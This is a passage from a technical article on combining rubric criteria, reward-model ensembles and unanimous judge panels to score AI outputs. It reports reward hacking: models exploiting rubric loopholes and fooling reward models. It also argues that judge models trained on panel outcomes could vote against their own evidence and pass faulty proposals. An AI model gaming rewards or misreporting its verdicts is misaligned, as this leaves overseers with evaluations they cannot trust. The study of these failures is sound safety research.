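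The researchers also tried to improve the weights. They tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed formatting criteria and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before. This may be partly because each criterion counts for little in a rubric of 30. If all start with equal weights, tripling one gives it only 3/32 of the total, or about 9%.

Equal weights do not ensure equal influence either. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that return a degree of confidence for each criterion instead of a yes or no. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that do not. With equal weights, a criterion with a larger gain has more influence on the total.

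Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. Even when the true labels guided the adjustment, the share of answer groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One cause is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues did better by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers. This suits criteria of similar importance, but it is the opposite of a veto because it limits how much a single serious failure can count.

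### Where the effect was weaker

The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on science, dialogue and writing. They scored 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
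| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on the weighted sum improved the model at writing. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that a writing model may work extra material into the text instead of appending it. In dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one, even though the trained model scored lower. The judges disagreed about science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the longer and more complete answers and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

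Changing the formula was also not enough in science. The science criteria require actual derivations, so naming an item earned nothing, and grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). This makes sense if the reader wants a complete list, because each item is useful even when others are missing.

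### Masks, vetoes and dependency graphs

Other designs keep the weighted sum but restrict when it applies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion as essential or additional. They multiply the sum by a mask that is 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two essential criteria, and 1 otherwise. Additional criteria can therefore raise the score of an answer only if it is already acceptable on the essential ones. On 15 image-understanding benchmarks, their method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data, while a reward that checked only the final answer averaged between 76.4 and 77.4. The two methods use entirely different rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

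Whether the mask vetoes an answer depends partly on the other answers in its group, because Yu and colleagues first rescale each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1 within the group. They do this to make small differences easier to learn from. If the pass mark is 0.5 and three answers score 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95 on an essential criterion, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.3 and 1. The middle answer then loses its whole reward, even though its original score was above the pass mark.

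A veto can also target specific exploits. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the high score came from a loophole, the system rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint against the exploit. In one case the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric asked only for "a script", and the model returned Python code. The new constraint required a broadcast script. Any answer that violates such a constraint gets a reward of zero:

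R_veto = R × Π s_r

where the product runs over the constraints, and s_r is 1 if the answer respects constraint r and 0 if it does not.

Li and colleagues then tested the same constraints as ordinary terms in the average. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the veto scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 80.8 without it. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult user requests, the model scored 5.3 with the veto and 3.4 without it. The differences are modest, but the veto did better on every benchmark they report. This is the most direct evidence for a veto among these designs, because the comparison changes only how the constraints enter the reward.

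The benefit depended on finding real exploits, since a veto gives a mistaken constraint as much power as a correct one. The system's decisions about exploits agreed with human reviewers 99.1% of the time with the reference answer and 67.1% without it. Training without the reference gave an InfoBench score of 77.4, worse than the 81.2 from an ordinary rubric with no exploit detection.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, replace the all-or-nothing rule with a dependency graph. Some criteria only make sense if another one holds. For example, an answer should get less credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. If p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, the adjusted score is

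q_i = p_i × Π (q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji)

where the product runs over the criteria j on which i depends, and λ_ji is the share of credit that survives if j fails. Setting every λ to 1 gives the ordinary sum, while setting it to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts gives a strict gate. Lv and colleagues use 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in a certain context. Suppose that the use of evidence scores 0.9 and factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.4. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.47. The sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict gate that treats 0.4 as a failure would count nothing.

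Averaged over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, a Qwen2.5 model scored 66.4 when trained on the sum, 64.0 with strict gating and 72.6 with the softer rule. The three methods ranked in the same order for a Llama model. A version with randomly rewired dependencies did slightly worse than the sum on the medical benchmark, so the graph itself mattered too. These benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so higher scores could in principle hide the same problem that coverage did. But human evaluators preferred the softer rule's answers to the sum's in 73% of the comparisons that were not ties.

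Strict gating did worse than the sum here, which is somewhat surprising because strict grouping did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Strict gating may have done worse because it removed too much valid credit. In human-labelled cases where the prerequisite held, it kept only 23% of the credit the answer deserved, while the softer rule kept 65%. In the grouping experiment, by contrast, the judge read a group's criteria together and returned one verdict, so an error on one criterion did not automatically cancel the others.

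A weighted sum can also produce good results without an overall veto. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents on a weighted sum of four scores, which cover safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safe responses and helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict criterion is penalized on the score that includes it, but the other three scores still count. Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9, but its accuracy at calling tools also fell, from 83.7 to 79.5.

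Removing only the score for safe responses lowered the safety measure (100 minus average risk) by 12 points. Removing only the score for safe inputs raised it by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy at calling tools by 3.8. Helpfulness is a legitimate objective for these agents, so some trade-off between the scores is part of the design.

### What a veto costs in training

GRPO trains a model only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group gets zero, the rewards don't show which was closest to being right. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. Under a weighted sum, the answers will usually get different rewards. If an answer must meet all ten criteria to get any reward, its chance is 1 in 1,024, and a group of eight answers will contain a rewarded one less than 1% of the time.

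The single-group version of ProRubric shows a milder form of this problem. In about two thirds of its groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. It matched the multi-group version on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage, which is consistent with a weaker learning signal.

Loye and colleagues saw a more severe failure when they trained GLM-4.7-Flash on each of two coarser rewards. One multiplied several yes-or-no checks, and the other used a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. Both left the model unable to call tools, with an accuracy of 0.0, compared with 71.0 for the weighted sum of four scores. The coarse rewards also checked different things from the weighted sum, so the result does not prove that multiplication caused the failure. The Qwen models trained on the same two rewards did not collapse.

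The other problem with requiring an answer to pass every check is that judges make mistakes. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but all of them right on only 87.3% of answers, with about three criteria per answer. Longer rubrics make this worse. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, an answer that meets all 30 criteria in a rubric will pass every check only 21% of the time. A weighted sum with equal weights would give the same answer 95% of the full reward on average.

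A veto does not help when the judge passes something it should fail. Yu and colleagues tested their judge with answers designed to deceive it, and it gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the tests. It did so on 11.5% of the tests with answers that reasoned about the problem but never gave a final answer. Training can make these errors more common, because it makes answers that earn undeserved reward more likely.

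### The mean and the minimum in reward-model ensembles

Instead of a rubric, many developers use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and gives each answer a single score. They may train several reward models and combine their scores to make the result harder to exploit. The models in such an ensemble are redundant components, and taking the lowest score gives each of them something close to a veto.

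Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are two ends of one formula. For K reward models with scores r_1 to r_K, the combined reward is

R_β = −β log( (1/K) Σ e^(−r_i / β) )

R_β approaches the mean as β becomes very large and the minimum as β approaches zero. If eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives about 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, so a designer can choose how much weight to give a suspicious minority by setting β.

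Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It approximates the same formula and is exact if the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution. But it can lower the score too far. With the multiple that corresponds to β = 0.1, the example answer gets about −0.09, which is below the scores from all ten models.

Cautious rules, such as using the lowest score in the ensemble, help when the reward models make different mistakes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a model trained on the ensemble mean quickly finds answers that fool some of the reward models but not all. Under the minimum, those answers score low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which cautious rules substantially reduced this exploitation, particularly when the human preference labels contained errors.

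But the minimum can also do worse than the mean. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that this happens when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike. They attribute it to lost information, since the minimum uses only the lowest score. A model that gives unusually low scores, or that wrongly gives a good answer a low score, then determines the reward.

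Neither rule removes a bias that all the reward models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the mean of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training converges on whatever scores best under the biased average. Similarly, if every reward model overrates long answers, the minimum of their scores will also be too high.

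Using more varied models is a more promising remedy. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ensembles hold up better in training when their members are pretrained separately than when they are all fine-tuned from one base model. Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning, so developers can most easily afford ensembles that share a base model, whose members are the most likely to make the same errors.

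## How unanimity changes errors and throughput

Adding a component to a unanimous panel can turn an acceptance into a rejection, but never the reverse. False acceptances therefore fall or stay the same, and so do correct acceptances. How much each falls depends on whether the components are redundant or specialised, and on how often they make the same mistake.

### Independent, redundant components

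Suppose five redundant components each accept 95% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Unanimity then accepts 0.95^5 of the good proposals, or 77.4%, and 0.3^5 of the bad ones, or 0.24%. If a rule needs only k of n votes, and each component accepts with probability p, the rule accepts with probability

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

where j runs from k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components from n. A majority vote of five is the same as weighted scoring with equal weights, a threshold of 0.6 and scores that are either 0 or 1. The last column below assumes that 5% of proposals are bad.

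| Votes needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 16.3% | 95.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 3.1% | 93.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.24% | 73.5% |

In that case, 500 of 10,000 proposals are bad. The majority rule accepts about 82 bad proposals and rejects 11 good ones, while unanimity accepts about one bad proposal and rejects 2,149 good ones. Unanimity therefore causes about 27 extra false rejections for each false acceptance it prevents, so it is the better rule only if a false acceptance does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false rejection.

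More generally, let b be the share of proposals that are bad, and let c_A and c_R be the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. If the majority accepts shares M_g and M_b of the good and bad proposals, and unanimity accepts U_g and U_b, unanimity is better when

c_A / c_R > (1 − b)(M_g − U_g) / (b(M_b − U_b))

The right-hand side is about 1.4 if half of the proposals are bad, and 139 if only 1% are. Unanimity is therefore hardest to justify when bad proposals are rare, unless each one does a lot of damage.

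Most of the drawback of unanimity comes from requiring the last vote. By the same calculation, with 5% of proposals bad, requiring four votes out of five is better than requiring a majority once a false acceptance is about three times as harmful as a false rejection. Unanimity is better than four out of five only when a false acceptance is more than about 136 times as harmful. Between those ratios, a designer with five redundant components should tolerate one objection.

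Designers can also make the components more lenient. Each component must accept 99.0% of good proposals for a unanimous panel of five to accept 95% of them, and 99.7% for a panel of twenty to do so. A component that works well alone is therefore usually too strict for a unanimous panel, but loosening it lets more bad proposals through.

### Specialised components

The arithmetic changes when only one component can detect a hazard. Suppose an applicant is on a sanctions list but the loan is otherwise sound. The lender's sanctions component misses 10% of such matches, and each of the other five accepts 95% of these loans because it doesn't check the lists. If every score is 0 or 1, the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.6, at least four of the six components must accept, so the lender grants 98.0% of these loans. Even a sanctions component that never missed a match would reduce this only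 to 97.7%, because the other five can usually outvote it.

Under unanimity, the lender grants 7.7% of these loans. The sanctions component misses 10%, but another component sometimes blocks one of those by mistake. The share granted depends heavily on the quality of the sanctions component and very little on the panel's size.

False vetoes still accumulate across the panel. If each of the six components accepts 95% of sound loans, unanimity refuses 26.5% of them. Each new specialist raises the chance of a false veto for every applicant, but prevents false acceptances only where its own hazard is present. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 loans that the other five accept involve a sanctions match. The sanctions component catches nine of them and wrongly blocks about 500 of the rest. Its veto is worth having only if a loan to a sanctioned person costs more than about 55 times as much as refusing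 a sound one. That may well be true of sanctions, but it is much less likely for a component that checks house style.

When several judges do the same task, a majority can also overrule a lone objection. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), three language models checked claims against evidence. Each could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient, and the majority answer became the panel's verdict. The panel wrongly took a side on 28 of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. In 13 of these cases, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. Another 14 were unanimous, and one lacked a complete set of votes.

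Xu then tried a rule under which any one judge could block a one-sided verdict by reporting a conflict. The panel took a side on 10.0% of the conflicting claims, down from 18.7%, and correctly identified 89.3% of the conflicts, up from 77.3%. But its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%, and the 14 unanimous errors remained. All these figures depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not confirm with an independent review.

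### Errors that components share

If 10% of bad proposals deceive every component, unanimity accepts them all, however large the panel is. Suppose the five redundant components from before still each accept 30% of bad proposals overall, but 10% of bad proposals now deceive all five. Unanimity then accepts 10.0% of bad proposals instead of 0.24%. The majority's rate barely changes, from 16.3% to 16.9%, so the main advantage of unanimity is much smaller.

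Shared errors need not be so all-or-nothing. In Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, each problem has its own difficulty, which affects every model and so makes their errors correlated. If each of M components errs with probability e, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the probability that all of them err is

Π (ek + j) / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

where j runs from 0 to M − 1. Liu also multiplies by s^M, where s is the probability that a wrong model gives the wrong answer that other wrong models tend to give. Components that can only accept or reject have just one way to be wrong, so for them s is 1. With an error rate of 30% on bad proposals and a correlation of 0.39, the value that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured, five unanimous components accept 7.3% of bad proposals. Ten components accept 3.6%, whereas ten independent ones would accept fewer than one in 100,000.

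| Errors of the five components | Majority: good, bad accepted | Unanimity: good, bad accepted | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.9%, 16.3% | 77.4%, 0.24% | 27 |
| 10% of bad proposals deceive all five | 99.9%, 16.9% | 77.4%, 10.0% | 63 |
| Correlation of 0.39 on good and bad proposals | 96.5%, 26.9% | 87.3%, 7.3% | 9 |

The last row applies the same model to both kinds of proposal and shows that correlation can favor unanimity. When components tend to object to the same good proposals, their false vetoes overlap and unanimity wastes fewer proposals. The majority accepts 26.9% of bad proposals, which is hardly better than one component alone. A designer therefore needs to know which errors the components share. A few bad proposals that every component accepts weaken the case for unanimity, while a general tendency to find the same cases difficult can strengthen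 it.

Language models share enough errors that even their unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they appear. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and gave a unanimous answer on 319 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of those items, but these judges were right on 90.9%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights. The researchers took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the unanimous errors may be reasonable readings.

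The source of the components matters more than their number. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Liu found the same ordering, with correlations of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 within a family and 0.47 across families. Changing the model should therefore give a developer a more independent second opinion than changing the prompt. Even then, a majority vote may add little. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), majority votes among three small judge models added only 0.06 percentage points once accuracy was near 89%.

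A much larger test shows the effect of shared errors on a two-model veto. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, had models decide which of 119,695 abstracts to include in 23 medical reviews. The results for one pair were:

| Rule | Eligible studies kept | Ineligible studies kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 90.4% | 5.1% |
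| Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone | 82.3% | 1.8% |
| Both must include | 79.0% | 1.4% |
| Either may include | 93.7% | 5.5% |

If the two models had made independent errors, requiring both votes would have kept only about 0.09% of the ineligible studies. The actual figure was roughly fifteen times higher. Some of the shared errors probably arose because the researchers counted a study as eligible only if the original review finally included it, and some abstracts look suitable until someone reads the whole paper.

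This example also shows that a veto protects against only one kind of error. Requiring both models to vote for inclusion guards against including unsuitable studies, which a reviewer can discard later, but not against excluding eligible ones, which the reviewer will never see. To guard against missed studies, a designer should require both models to agree before excluding one, which is the same as letting either model include it.

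### Unanimous committees of language models

The most systematic test of unanimity among language models is Ullah and Serwadda's *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026). They asked 15 open models to write SQL database queries for 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten separate databases. The six best models then each judged all 492 queries the six had written. Each judge saw the request, the database structure and the query, and voted "correct" or "incorrect". Ullah and Serwadda tested all 63 possible committees of one to six judges, and accepted a query only if every member voted "correct".

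Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best committees of two or three still accepted nearly all correct queries and modestly reduced false acceptance, to below about 60%. With four or five judges, false acceptance became low and fairly uniform, but the committees also accepted fewer correct queries. The committee of six continued this trend.

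Adding a member to a unanimous committee can only make it stricter or leave it unchanged, so the useful question is whether its true-acceptance rate or its false-acceptance rate fell faster. Ullah and Serwadda measured this with Youden's J, the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate. The best single judges had a J just below 0.4, the best small committees did slightly better, and the larger committees had similar scores whatever their membership. However, J is a poor guide to cost. When 5% of proposals are bad, ranking committees by J implies that a false acceptance costs 19 times as much as a false rejection, which may be far from a given company's costs.

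Committee membership mattered as well as size. Committees with the two strongest models, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, often ranked near the top, while those with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. One weaker model, codellama:34b, had a J of about zero on its own queries, so its approval of them gave almost no information about whether they were good. Under unanimity, such a judge can still veto good queries written by other models.

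Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels of strong models over a single judge, and their results offer some support for this. But they tested no other voting rule, so the results don't show whether unanimity beats a majority or a weighted score. They prefer unanimity partly because a majority can amplify a bias that the judges share, but a unanimous panel can't correct a bias that every judge shares either. The false-acceptance rates are also less certain than one would expect from 492 queries, because they depend only on the wrong queries. There were relatively few of these, since five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request.

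### Agreement as a filter

Unanimity can also indicate when to trust an answer. In Liu's experiments, four models from different developers each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and the system could then answer only when enough of them agreed. Coverage is the share of problems the system answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answering everything | All four agree: coverage, accuracy | At least three agree: coverage, accuracy |
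|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0%, 99.5% | 94.2%, 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4%, 92.5% | 71.8%, 88.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1%, 76.9% | 31.3%, 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0%, 70.2% | 77.7%, 55.9% |

On MATH-500, requiring unanimity removed nearly all the errors and still left 85% of the problems answered. Whether that was worth the lost coverage depends on how often the withheld answers were right. The figures imply that when exactly three models agreed, their answer was right about 89% of the time on MATH-500, so requiring the fourth vote discarded mostly correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, the implied accuracy was only about 33%, so most of the answers discarded for lack of a fourth vote were wrong.

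The lower ceilings on GPQA and MMLU-Pro come from problems where all four models gave the same wrong answer. No stricter agreement rule can catch these, because the models already agree. On MMLU-Pro this happened on 14.3% of 1,000 questions, partly because each question has only ten options and wrong models often choose the same one. The GPQA ceiling is less certain, since the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on six of those. Liu found that two of the six were correct answers in a form the grading program didn't recognise.

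The other four errors had common causes. In one chemistry problem, all four models followed the usual textbook convention and gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the expected answer was per gram. Models trained independently can evidently still learn the same habits.

Agreement among models on the answer to a mathematics problem is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote to accept a proposal. Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that err will often disagree. Judges checking a finished proposal can only accept or reject it, so any two that miss a fault in it will agree.

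The filter also does not have to run every model on every problem. Liu tested a version that runs two models first and runs the other two only if the first two disagree. It matched the full panel's accuracy on all five benchmarks tested. It needed all four models for 11% of problems on MATH-500, averaging 2.2 model calls per problem, and for 70% on GPQA, averaging 3.4.

### Strategic voting

So far, we have assumed that every component reports what it found. In economic theory, people who care about a group's decision may have reason to vote against their own evidence, and unanimity can make this worse. Feddersen and Pesendorfer made this argument in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false acceptance, because conviction and acceptance both require everyone's consent.

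A juror's vote can change the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict, so a juror who wants the right verdict should assume that they do. If the others are voting based on their own evidence, their votes are strong evidence of guilt. A juror with weak evidence of innocence may then conclude that the defendant is probably guilty and vote to convict.

The same reasoning applies to six redundant components if each reads a proposal correctly 70% of the time and half of the proposals are bad. Five sincere acceptances are (0.7 / 0.3)^5, or about 69, times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. If the sixth component detects a fault, that reading is only 2.3 times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one. Together, the six readings make the proposal about 97% likely to be good, so the sixth component will accept it if it gives both errors equal weight.

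If every component did this all the time, their acceptances would no longer carry any information. The theory therefore looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no component can improve on by changing its own vote. Here, a component that sees a fault accepts anyway 65% of the time. The results are:

| Rule and behaviour | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Overall error rate |
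|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 11.8% | 0.07% | 44% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 51.5% | 18.6% | 34% |
| Four of six, sincere votes | 74.4% | 7.0% | 16% |

With strategic voting, unanimity accepts more bad proposals than the four-vote rule and also rejects more good ones. The comparison is fair because sincere voting is itself an equilibrium under the four-vote rule in this example. But strategic voting reduces the overall error rate under unanimity, because the components compensate for a rule that is too strict for their own aims. Strategic voting is most dangerous when the designer chose unanimity because false acceptances are very harmful, and the components don't share that view. If they do treat a false acceptance as nine times as bad as a false rejection, the strategic panel accepts only 0.44% of bad proposals, though this is still six times the sincere rate.

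The basic model assumes that jurors share the same aims, each receive one of two possible signals, and vote once without talking. It also treats anything short of a unanimous vote to convict as an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to this model. Jurors with similar aims who can share their evidence no longer need to infer one another's evidence from hypothetical votes. If acquittal also requires unanimity and a split jury produces a mistrial, a single vote can change the outcome when all the others favour acquittal, as well as when they all favour conviction, which gives jurors a reason to vote sincerely.

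The range of possible evidence also matters. Duggan and Martinelli (1998) allowed signals of every strength and found that unanimity is biased toward convicting the innocent only under a certain condition. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, explain why. A decision that needs k votes depends on the k-th highest signal, so a unanimous decision depends on the lowest one. As a jury grows, rules that require a fixed proportion of votes below 100% become reliable under mild conditions, but unanimity does so only if a single juror can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence.

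In the six-component example, a fault would have to be more than 69 times as likely to appear in a bad proposal as in a good one to outweigh five acceptances. A vague impression from a language model is unlikely to meet that standard. A counterexample that makes a program crash would meet it easily, so even a strategic component that found one should object.

Laboratory evidence supports the theory's account of how individuals vote better than its prediction about verdicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six people under majority or unanimity rules, and let some groups deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Yet groups that had to be unanimous produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority groups, contrary to the theory.

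Deliberation may not work equally well for language models. Laddha and colleagues had three judge models give verdicts, then criticise and revise them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they never became unanimous. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. The models were small and the debates followed one protocol, but the result shows that exchanging arguments can spread errors as well as evidence.

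Unanimity can also cause problems when members have different aims. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites an argument by Bouton and colleagues (2018) that unanimity does worse than a majority rule with veto power when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose an option. When the veto is separate from the vote, a member can vote against a proposal without necessarily blocking it.

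Most current components probably don't vote strategically. A program that searches a sanctions list returns the same result under any decision rule, and Ullah and Serwadda's judges received no information about the rest of the committee. The argument applies only to a component that acts to improve the joint decision and adjusts its behaviour to the rule and to what the others' votes imply. A language model could meet these conditions if it were told about the panel and instructed to help the panel reach the best outcome.

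Training could produce the same behaviour without deliberate reasoning. Suppose a developer rewards each component for the quality of the panel's final decision. Under unanimity, a component's verdict affects that reward only on proposals that all the others accept. If the others are accurate, most of these proposals are good, so training will tend to teach the component to ignore weak signs of a fault. Rewarding each component for the accuracy of its own verdict on every proposal removes this incentive.

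The effect is also much weaker among specialised components. Acceptances from the profit and affordability components are almost no evidence of whether a borrower is on a sanctions list, so they give the sanctions component little reason to discount its own finding. But if the lender ran six fraud models and trained them together on the final decision, each could learn to rely on the other five to detect forgeries.

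## Deadlock under unanimity and an experiment on ways out

Unanimous veto can deadlock a system for three reasons. Acceptance may be so rare that no proposal has passed yet. The components' standards may be incompatible, so no proposal can pass. Or a component may return no verdict, which leaves the system with neither an acceptance nor an objection. Waiting for more proposals helps only in the first case.

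Computer scientists also use "deadlock" for a circular wait, in which each program holds something that another one needs. In *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark for that problem, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs under the default protocol, and in none when they could exchange three rounds of messages before acting. The components discussed here judge proposals rather than compete for resources as those agents do.

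### Rare acceptance and incompatible standards

If six components each independently accept half of all proposals, one proposal in 64 passes. A lender with 1,000 applications would still grant about 16 loans. If the components' standards were incompatible, it would grant none, however many people applied. Reading the standards is usually a quicker way to tell these situations apart than watching the record of decisions, because even when one proposal in 64 passes, there is a 5% chance that the next 190 will all fail.

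Suppose the lender's profit component rejects any loan under $10,000 because smaller loans would not cover the lender's costs. The default-risk component rejects any loan that takes more than 36 months to repay. For one applicant, the affordability component rejects payments above $250 a month. Even without interest, 36 payments of $250 repay only $9,000, so this applicant cannot get a loan.

No component has made a mistake here, and more accurate components would give the same result. Any two of the standards can be met together, so a designer who tested the components in pairs would find no conflict. A $10,000 loan can be repaid in 36 months at about $278 a month or in 40 months at $250 a month, and a $9,000 loan meets both the time limit and the payment limit. The conflict also depends on the applicant, since someone who could afford $300 a month could repay $10,800 in the time allowed.

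A single component can cause the same result if nothing could ever satisfy it. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses this deliberately to make the language models behind online scams waste computation. It sets up three roles that must agree. A formalist accepts only a mathematical derivation, an engineer demands evidence from running code, and a sceptic always finds another unresolved assumption. A proposal could in principle include both a derivation and working code, so the sceptic is the main reason agreement is impossible. Each of the sceptic's objections starts another round in which all three models run again. Only the latest objection carries over, which keeps the conversation from growing long enough to hit a length limit. Only an outside limit on rounds, tokens, time or safety stops the loop.

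### When a component does not answer

Database designers have dealt for decades with components that fail to respond. Suppose paying out a loan requires one database to debit the lender's account and another to credit the borrower's. Both changes must happen, or neither. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic method, two-phase commit. A coordinating program checks whether each database is ready, and each one that is ready replies "prepared". Before it replies, a database can still abort, which cancels the whole transaction. After that, it cannot abort on its own. If every database is prepared, the coordinator sends them all a command to commit, which makes the changes permanent.

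Each database therefore has a veto. A refusal is easy to handle because it settles the outcome, and the coordinator can signal the others to abort. A missing reply is ambiguous because the database may have crashed or may just be slow, or the network may have lost its message. The coordinator waits for a limited time and then aborts, which is safe for the accounts because no database can have committed yet.

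A missing decision is harder to handle than a missing vote. Suppose both databases have replied "prepared" and the coordinator then fails. It may have decided to abort, or it may have decided to commit and perhaps already told one of the databases. If a database guesses wrong, the borrower could receive money that never left the lender's account. Both databases must therefore wait until someone repairs the coordinator. A time limit does not help, because neither committing nor aborting by default is safe.

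Gray and Lamport solve this by using several coordinators and requiring only a majority of them to be working, so three coordinators can tolerate one failure and five can tolerate two. The majority protects the record of the decision, but the vote must still be unanimous, and any database can veto the transaction. An AI panel needs a similar precaution. If the program that applies the rule crashes just after six acceptances, and nothing else has stored the outcome, the lender cannot tell whether it has already paid out the loan, and running the program again might pay it twice.

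Gray and Lamport also require a transaction to commit if every database is prepared and nothing fails. Without this requirement, the databases could avoid disagreement by always aborting, but no transaction would ever go through. Similarly, a panel that rejects everything has no false acceptances. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that a deterministic method that assumes nothing about timing cannot guarantee both consistency and progress if even one participant may fail. Designers therefore need time limits, and with them a system will sometimes treat a slow component as a failed one.

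Language models can also fail to reach a decision when they have nothing to disagree about. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of the assigned numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without malicious agents ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and agreement on an invalid number was rare.

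These were small models. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of runs and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%, so current frontier models may do much better. Qwen3-14B's success rate also rose from 59.1% to 75.4% when the instructions no longer mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although no agent was malicious in either case.

### Time limits and defaults

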